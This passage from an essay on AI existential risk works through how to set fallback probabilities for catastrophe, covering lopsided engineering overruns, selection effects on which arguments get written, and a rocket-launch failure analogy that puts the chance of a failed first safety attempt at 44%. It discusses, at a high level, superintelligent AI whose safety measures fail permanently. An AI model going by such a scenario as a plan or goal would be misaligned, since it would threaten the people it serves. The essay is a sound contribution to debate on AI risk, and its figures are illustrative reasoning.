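If errors are equally likely in both directions, more uncertainty raises the optimist's estimate and lowers the pessimist's. Yudkowsky argues that errors in engineering are lopsided, because hard projects tend to take longer than people expect. In the last column, accounting for this tendency raises the optimist's estimate to 50% but only returns the pessimist's to 84%. The extra uncertainty would make the pessimist more pessimistic only if the average overrun exceeded two years. A pessimist who knows that projects overrun has probably already included that in the 12 years.

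The lack of a second try can also be counted twice. It is a premise of Yudkowsky and Soares's case for near-certain extinction, so it has already raised m. It can't also support a high f without further evidence, because their case could fail because developers do get several tries. A reply to *Irretrievability* quotes Carlsmith's objection that "you do still get to learn from non-existential failures". If he is right, part of the case for a high f fails along with the original argument.

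### Which arguments people hear

People who distrust very high estimates have another reason to think the supporting arguments are flawed. Pope cites the economist Robin Hanson, who noticed that small groups with surprising beliefs develop their own language and arguments. Outsiders seldom learn these well enough to answer them, so they object in general terms, and the insiders conclude that their critics have no good reply.

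Some forecasters extend this to the arguments themselves. People who find the case for AI catastrophe convincing may spend years improving it, while those who find it absurd will usually work on something else. There will then be more published arguments for danger than against it, and they will be more polished, even if the evidence is evenly balanced. The same thing happens in religious apologetics, where believers write most of the detailed literature.

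This kind of selection makes a persuasive argument weaker evidence. Suppose a dedicated group would produce a persuasive case for danger 95% of the time if the danger is real, and 10% of the time if it isn't. Hearing a persuasive case should then raise an estimate from 10% to 51%. If the group is so dedicated that it would produce a persuasive case 60% of the time even when the danger isn't real, the estimate should rise only to 15%.

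Reassuring arguments are selected differently. Yudkowsky complains in the Bankless interview that eminent scientists make up quick objections without studying the arguments, and that the heads of AI companies have jobs that depend on not caring. *Irretrievability* describes Soviet managers who limited how pessimistic anyone could be about the Chernobyl reactor. AI companies have a similar incentive to spread reassurance, although several of their leaders have publicly given high estimates of the risk. A reassuring argument may therefore also have a high chance of being flawed, because someone profits from it or because it was made quickly.

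If few able sceptics work on the subject, refuting the existing case for safety is also weak evidence of danger, because there may be a better case that nobody has written. Pope's long reply is an exception, written by someone inside the field.

Selection also affects the choice of fallback estimate. A reader who suspects that a community has produced a one-sided argument can't fall back on that community's average estimate. The views of AI company executives would be no better as a fallback for a reader who doubts a reassuring argument.

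### A fallback from the launch record

People who worry about AI can defend a substantial fallback without assuming anything about the goals of superintelligent machines. In Day's count, 44% of first launches failed outright. If somebody builds a superintelligence, and the first attempt to make it safe is about as likely to fail, f is 44% multiplied by the chance that such a failure becomes a permanent catastrophe. That chance could be small, since failed launches didn't stop engineers from trying again. f is about 9% if the chance is 20%, and about 0.4% if it is 1%.

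With a 10% chance of a flaw, these fallbacks keep a near-zero estimate from falling below about 0.9% or 0.04%, both far above Thorstad's 0.00002%. To hold Thorstad's estimate, someone who accepts the comparison with rockets, expects superintelligence to be built and allows a 10% chance of a flaw would have to believe that at most one such failure in about 220,000 would be permanent.
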